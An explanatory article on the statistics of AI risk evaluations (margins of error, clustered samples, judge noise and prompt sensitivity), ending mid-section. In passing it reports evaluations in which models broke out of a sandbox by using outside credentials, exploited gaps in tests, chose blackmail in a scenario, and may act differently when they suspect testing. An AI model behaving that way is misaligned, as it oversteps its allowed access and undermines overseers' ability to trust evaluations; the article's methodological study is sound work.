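# When validity checks overturn the headline result of an AI model risk assessment

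## From a test score to a claim about risk

A single-model risk assessment is an attempt to establish how dangerous or trustworthy one particular AI model is. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text and code. It can also operate a computer when other software gives it the tools. Evaluators give the model questions or tasks, mark its responses, and summarize the marks. The headline result is the figure or finding on which the summary bases its conclusion. It may be the share of responses that were harmful, a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), or a finding of "no significant difference" between two groups. A validity check is any further analysis or test run that helps to establish whether the headline result means what readers take it to mean, such as rereading the transcripts, repeating the run, correcting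 the statistics or adding a comparison. A check may leave the conclusion unchanged or overturn it.

### Who assesses models, and what depends on the result

Much of this testing happens inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard noted in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model and describes the tests behind its release.

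Government institutes also run tests. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, offers developers advice based on the institute's three years of testing the most capable models, and says it does not seek to mandate requirements. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. That office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as lacking a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. There are also outside auditors, such as METR,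 a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, but developers can limit their access or choose not to use them.

Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and "CB-2" capabilities if it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, placed that model in CB-1 but not in CB-2, and Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to two earlier models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass to advance from one stage of development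 to the next, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its standards. A headline number that is too low may lead a company to release a model with weak safeguards, while one that is too high may keep biologists from using a tool that could help them.

### Six steps from responses to a conclusion

The fullest official guide to running such tests is probably the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a joint document from nine countries and the European Union. It concerns automated tests, mostly of what a model can do, and defers tests of how a model tends to behave. Its advice covers most of the steps from test items to a score, each of which can go wrong in a different way.

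Evaluators first choose the items, meaning the individual prompts or tasks, from a much larger set of possible ones. A sample chosen for convenience can be unrepresentative. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of a mathematics benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator exam. The examiners picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers.

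A test score also depends on the model's settings, such as how much reasoning the model may do, how random its output is, and which safeguards are on. The usual mistake is to assume that a result from one configuration holds in another. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and found that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it compared. That result is useful, but it isn't the refusal rate a customer would see.

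During the run, software sends the test items to the model and logs the responses. The copy of the model being tested may be degraded, for instance because the hosting company has compressed it to save memory, and this may not be apparent from the average score alone.

Scoring turns each response into a mark. The scorer can be a person, a simple program, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores another model's responses. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A scorer that checks only the final booking will pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way.

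Aggregation combines the marks, and the choice of rule can change the result greatly. If a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts, its mean score is 10%. Under pass@10, which counts the task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, its expected score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, provided the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, but the mean describes a typical attempt, while pass@10 describes what a user willing to try ten times would get.

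There is little guidance on the last step, interpretation, which the International Network put outside the scope of its document. A common mistake is to read the share of failures on a test as the probability of real-world harm. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve what users are exposed to, since nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how often the risky situations occur in practice, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in estimated risk.

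Developers usually argue from a test score to a verdict in several steps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case about misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from eight numbered claims, with a list of limitations. In a case like that, a test result can only serve as evidence for one or another of the claims. This is sensible, but it makes it harder to tell which result would have changed the verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but complained that the company had not made clear what higher number would have counted as reaching it.

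### Bias, variance and construct validity

Bias is error that pushes the result in the same direction every time. For example, an LLM judge that marks every response that names a poison as harmful will inflate the harm rate in every run. A larger test won't remove this bias, because it only estimates the inflated rate more precisely.

Variance is the scatter of results around their own average. If the same model gives 9% harmful responses to a set of prompts on Monday and 12% on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, that is variance. (The size of this day-to-day movement is the test's noise floor.)

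Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. A "safety" score that only counts refusals would give full marks to a model that refuses to explain how to bake bread. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed to judge tests of traits, such as personality, that no one can observe directly. Bean and colleagues set it out for language models as a chain in which a task stands in for a phenomenon, a metric scores the task, and the score supports a claim about the phenomenon only if every link is sound.

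Low variance does not protect against the other two problems. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes reliability as necessary but insufficient, because a benchmark can return the same score repeatedly while missing much of what it is supposed to cover. The usual margin of error reflects only variance, so it can be small even when a score has either of these problems.

### The margin of error of a proportion

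Suppose evaluators send 200 different prompts to a model, one response each, and 20 responses are harmful. The observed proportion p is 20/200 = 0.10. Another 200 prompts from the same source would have given a slightly different figure, and the standard error estimates how different:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.021

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed value to 1.96 above it. Here that is 0.10 ± 0.042, or about 5.8% to 14.2%. The 95% means that if the evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true rate. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. With 800 prompts, the interval would still run from 7.9% to 12.1%.

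The formula fails at the extremes, which is a problem for risk assessment because the most reassuring result is zero. If none of the 200 responses is harmful, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval with no width. But if a model's true rate of harmful responses is p, the probability of seeing none in 200 independent prompts is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which only drops to 5% when p is about 1.5%. So zero harmful responses in 200 prompts is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5%, which would produce about 15,000 harmful responses over a million similar requests.

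The sample size, n, can also be unclear. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, raised this problem in a comment that *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) reproduces. He described a test with 150 questions in three topics and ten sampled answers to each question, so n could be taken as 150 or 1,500. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 4.1 percentage points if n is 150 and 1.3 if n is 1,500. Answers to the same question tend to be similar (statisticians call this clustering), so using 1,500 generally makes the standard error too small.

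NIST's *New Report*, published by the US standards institute in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The simple formula gives a valid interval for the wider population, but the interval is too wide for the fixed questions because there is no uncertainty about which questions were in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when the evidence that they differ on similar questions in general is inconclusive.

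Many test-makers skip the calculation. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

### When there is only one model

Is 10% a lot? The interval cannot help with this. The trouble is that a response depends both on the model and on the prompt, and a test of one model sees only the two together. A simple formula from the theory of testing makes the problem exact. Let θ stand for the model's tendency to respond harmfully, and b for the resistance of a prompt, meaning how hard it is to get a harmful response with it. The probability p of a harmful response then follows from

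log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

If θ and the b of every prompt all increase by 1, the probabilities stay the same. A reckless model given mild prompts and a careful model given aggressive ones can therefore both score 20 in 200, and collecting more responses from one model cannot distinguish the two cases. If a second model answers the same prompts, subtracting one equation from the other cancels b and leaves θ₁ − θ₂, the difference between the models.

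There is some evidence against relying on experts to judge how hard the prompts are. NIST pooled the results of 22 models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels.

Testing a second model shows how far apart the two scores are, but it doesn't tie either score to a known level of safety. Yu and colleagues contrast safety scores with temperatures, which are comparable because physical events such as the freezing of water anchor the scale. Safety scores mostly lack such anchors. The nearest substitute would be a reference model that independent evidence shows to be safe or unsafe. If a safe reference model also produced 10% harmful responses, a 10% rate in the tested model would be little evidence of danger.

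Anthropic's test of sandbox escapes illustrates how comparing models can help interpret a score. The company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and a model could solve most of them only by getting out. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Taken alone, 3.1% might mean that the model stays inside its limits or that the scenarios rarely lead any model to leave. The rates for Mythos 5.1 (21%) and Mythos 5 (39%) rule out the second reading. With 1,800 independent scenarios, the margin on 3.1% is about 0.8 points either way, so the 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 is no different for practical purposes. The comparison does not establish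 why the rate fell. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models, apart from its twin Fable 5.2, and that could account for some of the drop.

Scores for "cheating", where a model exploits a gap in a test instead of doing the task, also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Its rate is 4.1% on a 25-scenario test by the start-up Gray Swan, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Neither figure is the model's true rate of cheating, if one exists. But the rough ordering of models is the same on both tests, with models from the Grok and Gemini families scoring above 70% on the first and above 50%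 on the second.

### Four outcomes of a check

A validity check tests the conclusion drawn from a score, not the score itself, so it helps to write the conclusion down first. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) makes stating the claim explicitly one of the preconditions for any validation. In an invented example, a new model gives 20 harmful responses in 200, its predecessor gives 8 in 200, and the evaluators conclude that the new model is more harmful. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 11 if the two sets of responses are independent.

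The conclusion is reversed if the corrected evidence supports the opposite one. For example, human readers might find that the LLM judge misclassified the new model's warnings as instructions and missed harmful passages deep in the older model's long replies, so that the real counts are 6 for the new model and 18 for the older one.

The headline result is weakened to "not shown" if the evidence no longer supports it but doesn't support the opposite either. Suppose the 200 responses from each model came from only 20 prompts, with ten responses to each. They would hold less information than responses to 200 separate prompts, so the interval around the difference between the models would widen and may well include zero. The new model could still be the more harmful one, but the test would not have shown that it is, or that the two models are equal.

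A check may also narrow the conclusion to certain conditions. If all the extra harmful responses occur in long conversations, the evaluators can keep their claim for those but have no grounds for it when users ask a single question.

The conclusion may also hold up, for example because a second judge and a fresh run return 21 and 8. Evaluators should publish that result too, since readers can put more weight on a conclusion that has passed a test it might have failed.

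A test score and the conclusion drawn from it can change independently. A correction that raises the new model's count from 20 to 30 changes the headline result but not the ranking. The 10% result can also stay the same in every recount and still stop being evidence of danger, if a model that nobody has reason to fear scores 10% on the same prompts.

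## Repeated samples counted as independent evidence

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators often sample several responses to each prompt. Counting every response as independent evidence generally makes the standard error too small, as in Ted Sanders's example of 150 questions with ten answers each. The size of the understatement depends on how similar the responses to the same prompt are.

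Suppose evaluators send a model 20 prompts and sample five responses to each. All five responses are harmful for four of the prompts, and none are harmful for the other 16. In total, 20 of the 100 responses are harmful, and the usual formula with n = 100 gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. But the second to fifth responses to each prompt only repeated the result of the first, so the evaluators have just 20 independent observations. With n = 20, the standard error is 8.9 points.

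### The design effect

Real models are rarely that consistent. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. For repeated responses, ρ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts. It is 1 in the example above, and it would be 0 if every prompt had the same chance of getting a harmful response.

Let each score have variance σ², and let any two responses to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of m responses to one prompt is then m variances plus m(m − 1) covariances:

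mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For independent responses it would be just mσ². The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Survey statisticians use it when, say, interviewers question several households on one street. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.3, five responses to one prompt provide about as much information as 2.3 responses to different prompts, and 50 provide about as much as 3.2. The limit is 1/ρ, or about 3.3, however many responses the evaluators sample.

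The cluster-robust standard error does the same job without a separate estimate of ρ, and it can handle clusters of different sizes:

SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²]

Here s_ic is the score of response i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall mean. Evaluators subtract the mean from each score, add up the differences within each cluster, square each cluster's total, and add the squares. The totals are large if responses to the same prompt tend to fall on the same side of the mean, but if the responses are unrelated, the differences mostly cancel. In the 20-prompt example, the 4 prompts that always got harmful responses each have a total of 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the other 16 each have a total of 5 × (−0.2) = −1. The squares add up to 4 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 80, and √80/100 gives 8.9 points again.

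Miller (2024) brought this technique from the social sciences to language-model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied it to benchmarks whose questions come in groups and computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three of them. The table gives the errors in points on a 100-point scale. Its last column divides the number of questions by the squared ratio of the two errors.

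| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | One maths problem, in several languages | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

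DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides less information about how well the models read. The correction tripled DROP's standard error and barely changed RACE-H's, which would have been hard to predict from the format alone because both tests consist of questions about passages. Miller also concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension tests were probably too narrow.

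Miller treats repeated answers to one question as another case of clustering and warns against pooling them. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the overall score by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

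Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, does not solve the problem. At temperature zero the repeats agree, but a true/false question that the model would have got right 60% of the time counts as always right. In the same illustration, this triples the variance between questions, which resampling cannot reduce. Evaluators would also be testing the model at a setting its users may not have.

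### Four flagged prompts out of 328

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) is mostly about how much a test with no harmful responses can establish, but it also re-examines a result from the model card (a forerunner of today's system cards) that Anthropic published for Claude 2 in July 2023. By Kaur's account, Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and four of its responses counted as more harmful than a fixed refusal.

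Four of the 328 prompts, or 1.2%, led to a flag, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and scored all 1,640, so the 1.2% is the share of prompts that led to a flag in five tries. Someone who sends a prompt once gets one response, so the rate that matters to them is the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which the card does not give.

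Dividing 4 by 1,640 gives 0.24%, but this assumes that each flagged prompt got exactly one harmful response. The card suggests otherwise, because in one of the four cases the attack disrupted about half of the sampled responses. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, the number of harmful responses lies between 5 and 18. This range takes "about half" as two or three responses and allows one to five for each of the other three prompts. It amounts to 0.3% to 1.1% of the responses, before any allowance for sampling error. The limits don't hold if the flagging rule was different, such as a threshold on the average score.

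Two models can have about the same per-prompt rate but very different per-response rates. For example, one model might give a harmful response 0.25% of the time whatever the prompt, while another always gives one for 1.2% of prompts and never for the rest. In a test of 328 prompts with five responses each, both models would average about four prompts with at least one harmful response, but the second would produce about five times as many harmful responses. With 100 responses per prompt, the first model would give at least one harmful response on 22% of prompts, and the second would still do so on 1.2%. So the per-prompt rate depends partly on how many responses the evaluators sample.

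Kaur considers the per-response rate better suited to claims about deployment, which seems right for ordinary users. The per-prompt rate is more relevant for an attacker who resubmits a prompt until it produces a harmful response, although a determined attacker would try more than five times. Listing how many of the five responses to each flagged prompt were harmful would have covered both cases.

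The interval of 0.33% to 3.09% also assumes that the 328 prompts are independent. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts often come from a modest number of templates and their paraphrases. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation (ρ) of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one. Evaluators should not simply put that smaller number into the formula for an exact interval, because the formula needs a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends publishing the exact interval alongside one from a model that allows for dependence, such as a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families of prompts.

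When human testers adapt their attack as they go, the cluster is even larger. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. A second trial would need a different tester or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

Developers have rarely published enough for outsiders to make these corrections. In a preliminary review of nine model reports and system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm result with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with information about dependence. The most recent of the nine dates from May 2025, so newer cards may include more of this information.

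### A significant difference that disappears

Clustering can also change the verdict on a comparison. Suppose evaluators write 20 scenarios in which a model could misbehave, and run an old and a new model 50 times in each. The old model misbehaves in 20% of its 1,000 runs and the new one in 26%. Treating all the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80/1,000 + 0.26 × 0.74/1,000) ≈ 0.019

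The 6-point difference is about 3.2 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7 points, and an evaluator summarizing the result would probably report that the new model misbehaves more.

Now suppose ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 1,000 runs of each model give about as much information as 64 independent runs. The standard error grows by a factor of √15.7, or almost four, to 7.4 points. The difference is then 0.8 standard errors, and the interval runs from about −9 to 21. Because the interval includes zero, the evaluation has not shown that the new model misbehaves more.

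The first calculation does show that the new model almost certainly misbehaves more on these 20 scenarios. NIST similarly distinguishes between the fixed questions of a benchmark and the wider population of similar questions. Readers of a risk assessment usually care about the wider population, because nobody will meet exactly those 20 situations in practice.

The evaluators could have spread the same number of runs over 200 scenarios, with five runs in each. The design effect would then be 2.2, and the same 6 points would be 2.2 standard errors. But a good scenario can take days to write, while another run takes minutes, which probably explains why so many tests have few scenarios and many runs.

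### Pairing

The correction above makes the standard error too large because it treats the two models' results as unrelated, even though both faced the same 20 scenarios. Much of the excess comes from variation between scenarios, since some lead almost any model to misbehave and others hardly ever do. Evaluators can remove much of this variation by subtracting the old model's rate from the new model's rate within each scenario, then computing the mean and standard error of the 20 differences.

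Miller gives the gain from pairing as a formula:

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' rates across the 20 scenarios. After the correction for clustering, the two models have standard errors of about 5.0 and 5.5 points. If r is 0.5, the paired standard error is 5.3 points, and the difference is still only 1.1 standard errors. If r is 0.9, the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the difference rises to 2.5 standard errors. With 20 differences, the threshold for significance is about 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 11 points and the original claim holds again, with a wider margin of error. The difference becomes significant when r reaches about 0.86.

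A correlation that high is plausible for two versions of the same model, but less so for models from different companies. The evaluators can compute it from their data, and having 50 runs per scenario helps because, with few runs, chance variation within each scenario obscures the agreement between the models. If ρ is 0.3 and the evaluators run each scenario only five times, the expected correlation is at most about 0.68, even if the models' true rates are perfectly correlated. With 50 runs, the limit is about 0.96.

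Pairing will do little to narrow the interval if the new model is much worse in some scenarios and better in others, because r will be low. The interval should be wide in that case, since a different set of scenarios might have favoured the new model.

### Three published results

Results are mixed across studies that have applied these corrections or could apply them. None of the three studies below is strictly a risk assessment, but each draws many test items from a smaller number of sources.

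Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short computer programs print. Training had three rounds, each with more programs that the model had got wrong, and Schröder repeated the whole process four times from different random seeds. The exam had 889 programs, and the gain was significant in every round of every repetition when each program was counted as independent. The weakest result was in the third round of one repetition, where the model gained 67 correct answers and lost 36 (p = 0.0015).

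But the 889 programs came from 25 templates, about 36 programs each, so a model that learns how one library function works may improve on many of them at once. With the programs clustered by template, the gains from the first two rounds remained significant in all four repetitions, but the third-round gain remained significant in only one. A more lenient one-sided test raised that to two, short of the three Schröder had required in advance.

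Schröder then drew up a new exam of 2,340 programs from 78 templates. On average the third round added 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.1 to 5.0 that allowed for both templates and repetitions. So the third-round gain that clustering had put in doubt was probably real, though only about half the 5.7 points measured on the first exam. The first-round gain, which had passed the clustered test easily, almost disappeared, with accuracy rising only from 8.3% to 8.7%. It had looked larger on the first exam because that exam contained only programs that the untrained model had failed in four attempts, so the score was almost certain to rise. Clustering widens the margin of error to match the true amount of evidence, but it doesn't correct a biased choice of items.

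In another study the headline result mostly survived. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the political stance of ten language models shifts with the wording of a question. For example, the researchers asked the same question about "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They also varied the political assumptions built into the questions, and collected both multiple-choice and free-text answers, which made 40 comparisons. All 40 were significant in a paired test, and 38 remained significant when the researchers clustered the answers by topic. The average shifts were large, at 0.74 points on a five-point scale for terminology and 1.14 for built-in assumptions.

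All 40 comparisons drew on the same ten topics, so the 38 significant results are far from 38 independent confirmations. If the models are unusually suggestible about a few of these topics, that would affect every comparison. The evidence that wording influences models is strong for these topics but weaker for topics in general.

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap based on far more items. The researchers wanted to know whether safety filters for image generators miss harm that only people from a particular culture would recognize, such as a coded political symbol in an ordinary street scene. They wrote 10,709 prompts and had LLM judges score each for harm from 0 to 10. A judge without cultural instructions scored the prompts 0.82 points lower on average than one instructed to take the perspective of the relevant region.

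The 10,709 prompts are not independent, because the researchers' software turned each documented symbol or practice into several scenes with different incidental details. But the clustering would have to be extreme to make the 0.82-point gap between the two judges' scores statistically insignificant. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3 points from prompt to prompt (an assumed figure), about 52 independent prompts would be enough to distinguish the gap from zero. The benchmark covers six regions and ten types of harm, and even if each of the 60 combinations counted as a single observation, the gap would remain significant, though barely.

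The judges are therefore a bigger worry here than sampling error. Jang and colleagues included 2,648 control prompts whose harm is obvious without cultural knowledge, and the two kinds of judge agreed on these. This counts against the possibility that cultural instructions just make a judge harsher. But the political and religious categories, which supply over a third of the culture-specific prompts, have no controls. The researchers also report that telling the judges to look for cultural meaning suppresses the effect, as does adding a warning against inflated scores to the regional instructions. Adding more prompts would not settle which wording gives the right answer.

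### When there are few clusters

The cluster-robust formula estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters in the test. The estimate is good when there are hundreds of clusters but unstable when there are only a handful. With so few, it also tends to be too low, because the formula compares each cluster with a mean calculated from those same clusters.

Schröder used a common adjustment that multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and replaces the 1.96 in the confidence interval with a larger value from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. This makes the interval about 7% wider for Schröder's 25 templates. It would be 22% wider with ten clusters, 58% wider with five, and about nine times as wide with two. The adjustment is approximate, and it is less reliable when a few clusters contain most of the items.

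The number of clusters also depends on the claim. Schröder's 25 templates are the clusters if the claim is that one trained model is better than another at programs of that kind. A claim that the training method works in general has to rest on the four repetitions. If the method had no effect, all four would still come out positive by chance one time in 16, so even four positive results give a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

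The method fails when there is only one cluster. Suppose evaluators run one blackmail scenario 1,000 times and the model chooses blackmail in 200 runs. The deviations from the mean within the cluster add up to zero, so the cluster-robust formula gives a standard error of zero. The adjusted version divides by G − 1, which is also zero, so its result is undefined.

The 1,000 runs establish the blackmail rate in that scenario to within about 2.5 percentage points. They contain no information about how the rate would change if the model had a different job or learned a different secret, because the job and the secret were the same in every run. Evaluators could take a value of ρ from another test. At 0.3, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to about three scenarios, but that figure would rest on an assumption about this scenario, not on evidence from the runs. To learn how the model behaves in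 other situations, the evaluators have to write scenarios that differ in substance, since twenty versions of the same plot with the names changed would still be close to one cluster.

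## Noise from the grader and from the computers that run the test

The corrections for clustering treat every mark as fixed. But an LLM judge can give the same response a different mark the second time, and the same model can respond differently on another company's servers. A test's noise floor is the amount a model's score changes when the test is repeated unchanged. If two models' scores differ by less than that, the test has not shown that the models differ.

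Evaluators can measure the noise floor in stages. They can first grade saved responses a second time, which isolates the variation from the judge. They can then generate and grade new responses, which adds the variation in the model's output.

### Why identical runs differ

Setting the temperature to zero rarely produces the same output every time, though many evaluators expect it to. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers affects the last digits of the sum. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. Now and then two candidate words have such close probabilities that rounding changes which one the model picks, and the rest of the response then builds on a different word.

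In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the researchers ran a safety test twice on four versions of a model, using the same prompts and files, with random sampling switched off. In one run the versions gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe responses out of 200, and in the other they ranked in a different order. One version looked unusually safe in only one of the two runs. At most 1% of each version's responses were identical across the runs, and the rest typically matched for a few hundred characters before diverging.

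The researchers also had the judge grade one run's saved responses five more times, and its verdicts were stable. That check could not have revealed the problem because it used the same text each time.

### Repeating the judge

An LLM judge may grade the same text differently when rerun, whereas a keyword search always gives the same result. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded saved answers from ten models ten times at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of a baseline model, the verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time between reruns, but the ranking mostly held. The same models made up the top group in every rerun, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Other judges had flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, and with the two noisier ones, the top three or top five changed in about half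 of the comparisons between reruns.

Rankings can stay the same even when many verdicts flip, because random flips tend to cancel. Suppose 100 of 500 verdicts change on a rerun, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower the model's score. The net change is typically about √100 = 10 verdicts, or 2 percentage points. If 40 verdicts change but all in the same direction, the score moves by 8 points.

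*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that rerunning the judge on Arena-Hard with no changes altered the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the total score by only about a point. Asking the judge for only a label lowered the total by 4.09 points.

Whether the remaining noise matters depends on how small a difference the evaluators want to detect. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images, three rounds of grading gave almost the same scores, and the gaps between models were much larger than the variation between rounds. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, the noise over ten rounds was also small, but it was about as large as the typical gap between models next to each other in the ranking, so the researchers advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

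Rerunning one judge also doesn't show what another judge would have decided. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, for instance because it belongs to a higher tier. Twelve of these expectations held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held under every judge that graded the pair.

### Twelve wordings of the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the judge's instructions. Six models each responded once to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded every response under 12 prompts. Each prompt asked for either a claim-by-claim check or one overall verdict, and either gave the judge an expert persona or used plain instructions. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations, all with the same definition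 of harm.

The table shows the share of responses the judge marked as harmful. The last column shows the largest change between versions that differed only in wording. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Tested model | Lowest and highest rate | Swing over all 12 prompts (points) | Swing from rewording alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 24.2 [20.4, 28.7] | 20.1 [16.4, 24.0] |
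| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 18.6 [15.3, 22.9] | 14.6 [11.8, 18.3] |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 17.1 [13.9, 21.2] | 13.9 [10.5, 17.3] |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 13.8 [11.0, 17.7] | 10.7 [8.3, 14.1] |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 4.2 [2.9, 6.5] | 3.6 [2.1, 5.5] |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 2.1 [0.8, 3.6] | 2.1 [0.8, 3.6] |

Most of the variation came from seemingly minor changes in wording. DeepSeek V3's rate was 13.3% when the prompt introduced the judge as "an expert in AI safety assessment" and 33.3% when it called the judge "a seasoned content safety specialist".

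The intervals account for the choice of requests but not for the judge's own variation, because the judge graded each response only once per prompt. That variation is probably too small to explain the large swings, but it could explain much of GPT-4.1's 2.1-point swing. If 5% of 400 verdicts flipped at random, the net change would typically be about one point. GPT-4.1's interval stays above zero, which is weak evidence of a real effect because the gap between the highest and lowest of 12 rates can never be negative.

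DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, so the conclusion that it was the least safe of the six models still holds. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt.

The swing also varied widely by type of harm. It was 39.6 points for the 100 copyright requests, enough on its own to move the overall rate by about 10 points. This is not very surprising, because whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful is open to interpretation. The swing for chemical and biological requests was 4.3 points, but the average rate there was only 5.5%, so the prompt could still make a large relative difference to the figure that matters most for catastrophic risk.

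Zhang had no human labels, so the study cannot show which of the 12 prompts gives the most accurate rate. A developer that publishes 13.3% and a critic who publishes 37.5% could both be reporting honestly.

### Counting only the changes above the jitter

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added the control that Zhang's study lacked. Their LLM judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then returned a verdict of safe or unsafe. The researchers wanted to know how often the verdict changes when the policy is reworded without changing its meaning.

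They first gave the judge each record three times, with identical input and the temperature set to zero. A record's jitter is the share of its three pairs of verdicts that disagree. If the verdicts are safe, safe and unsafe, two of the three pairs disagree, so the jitter is two-thirds. The judge's baseline is the average jitter over all the records.

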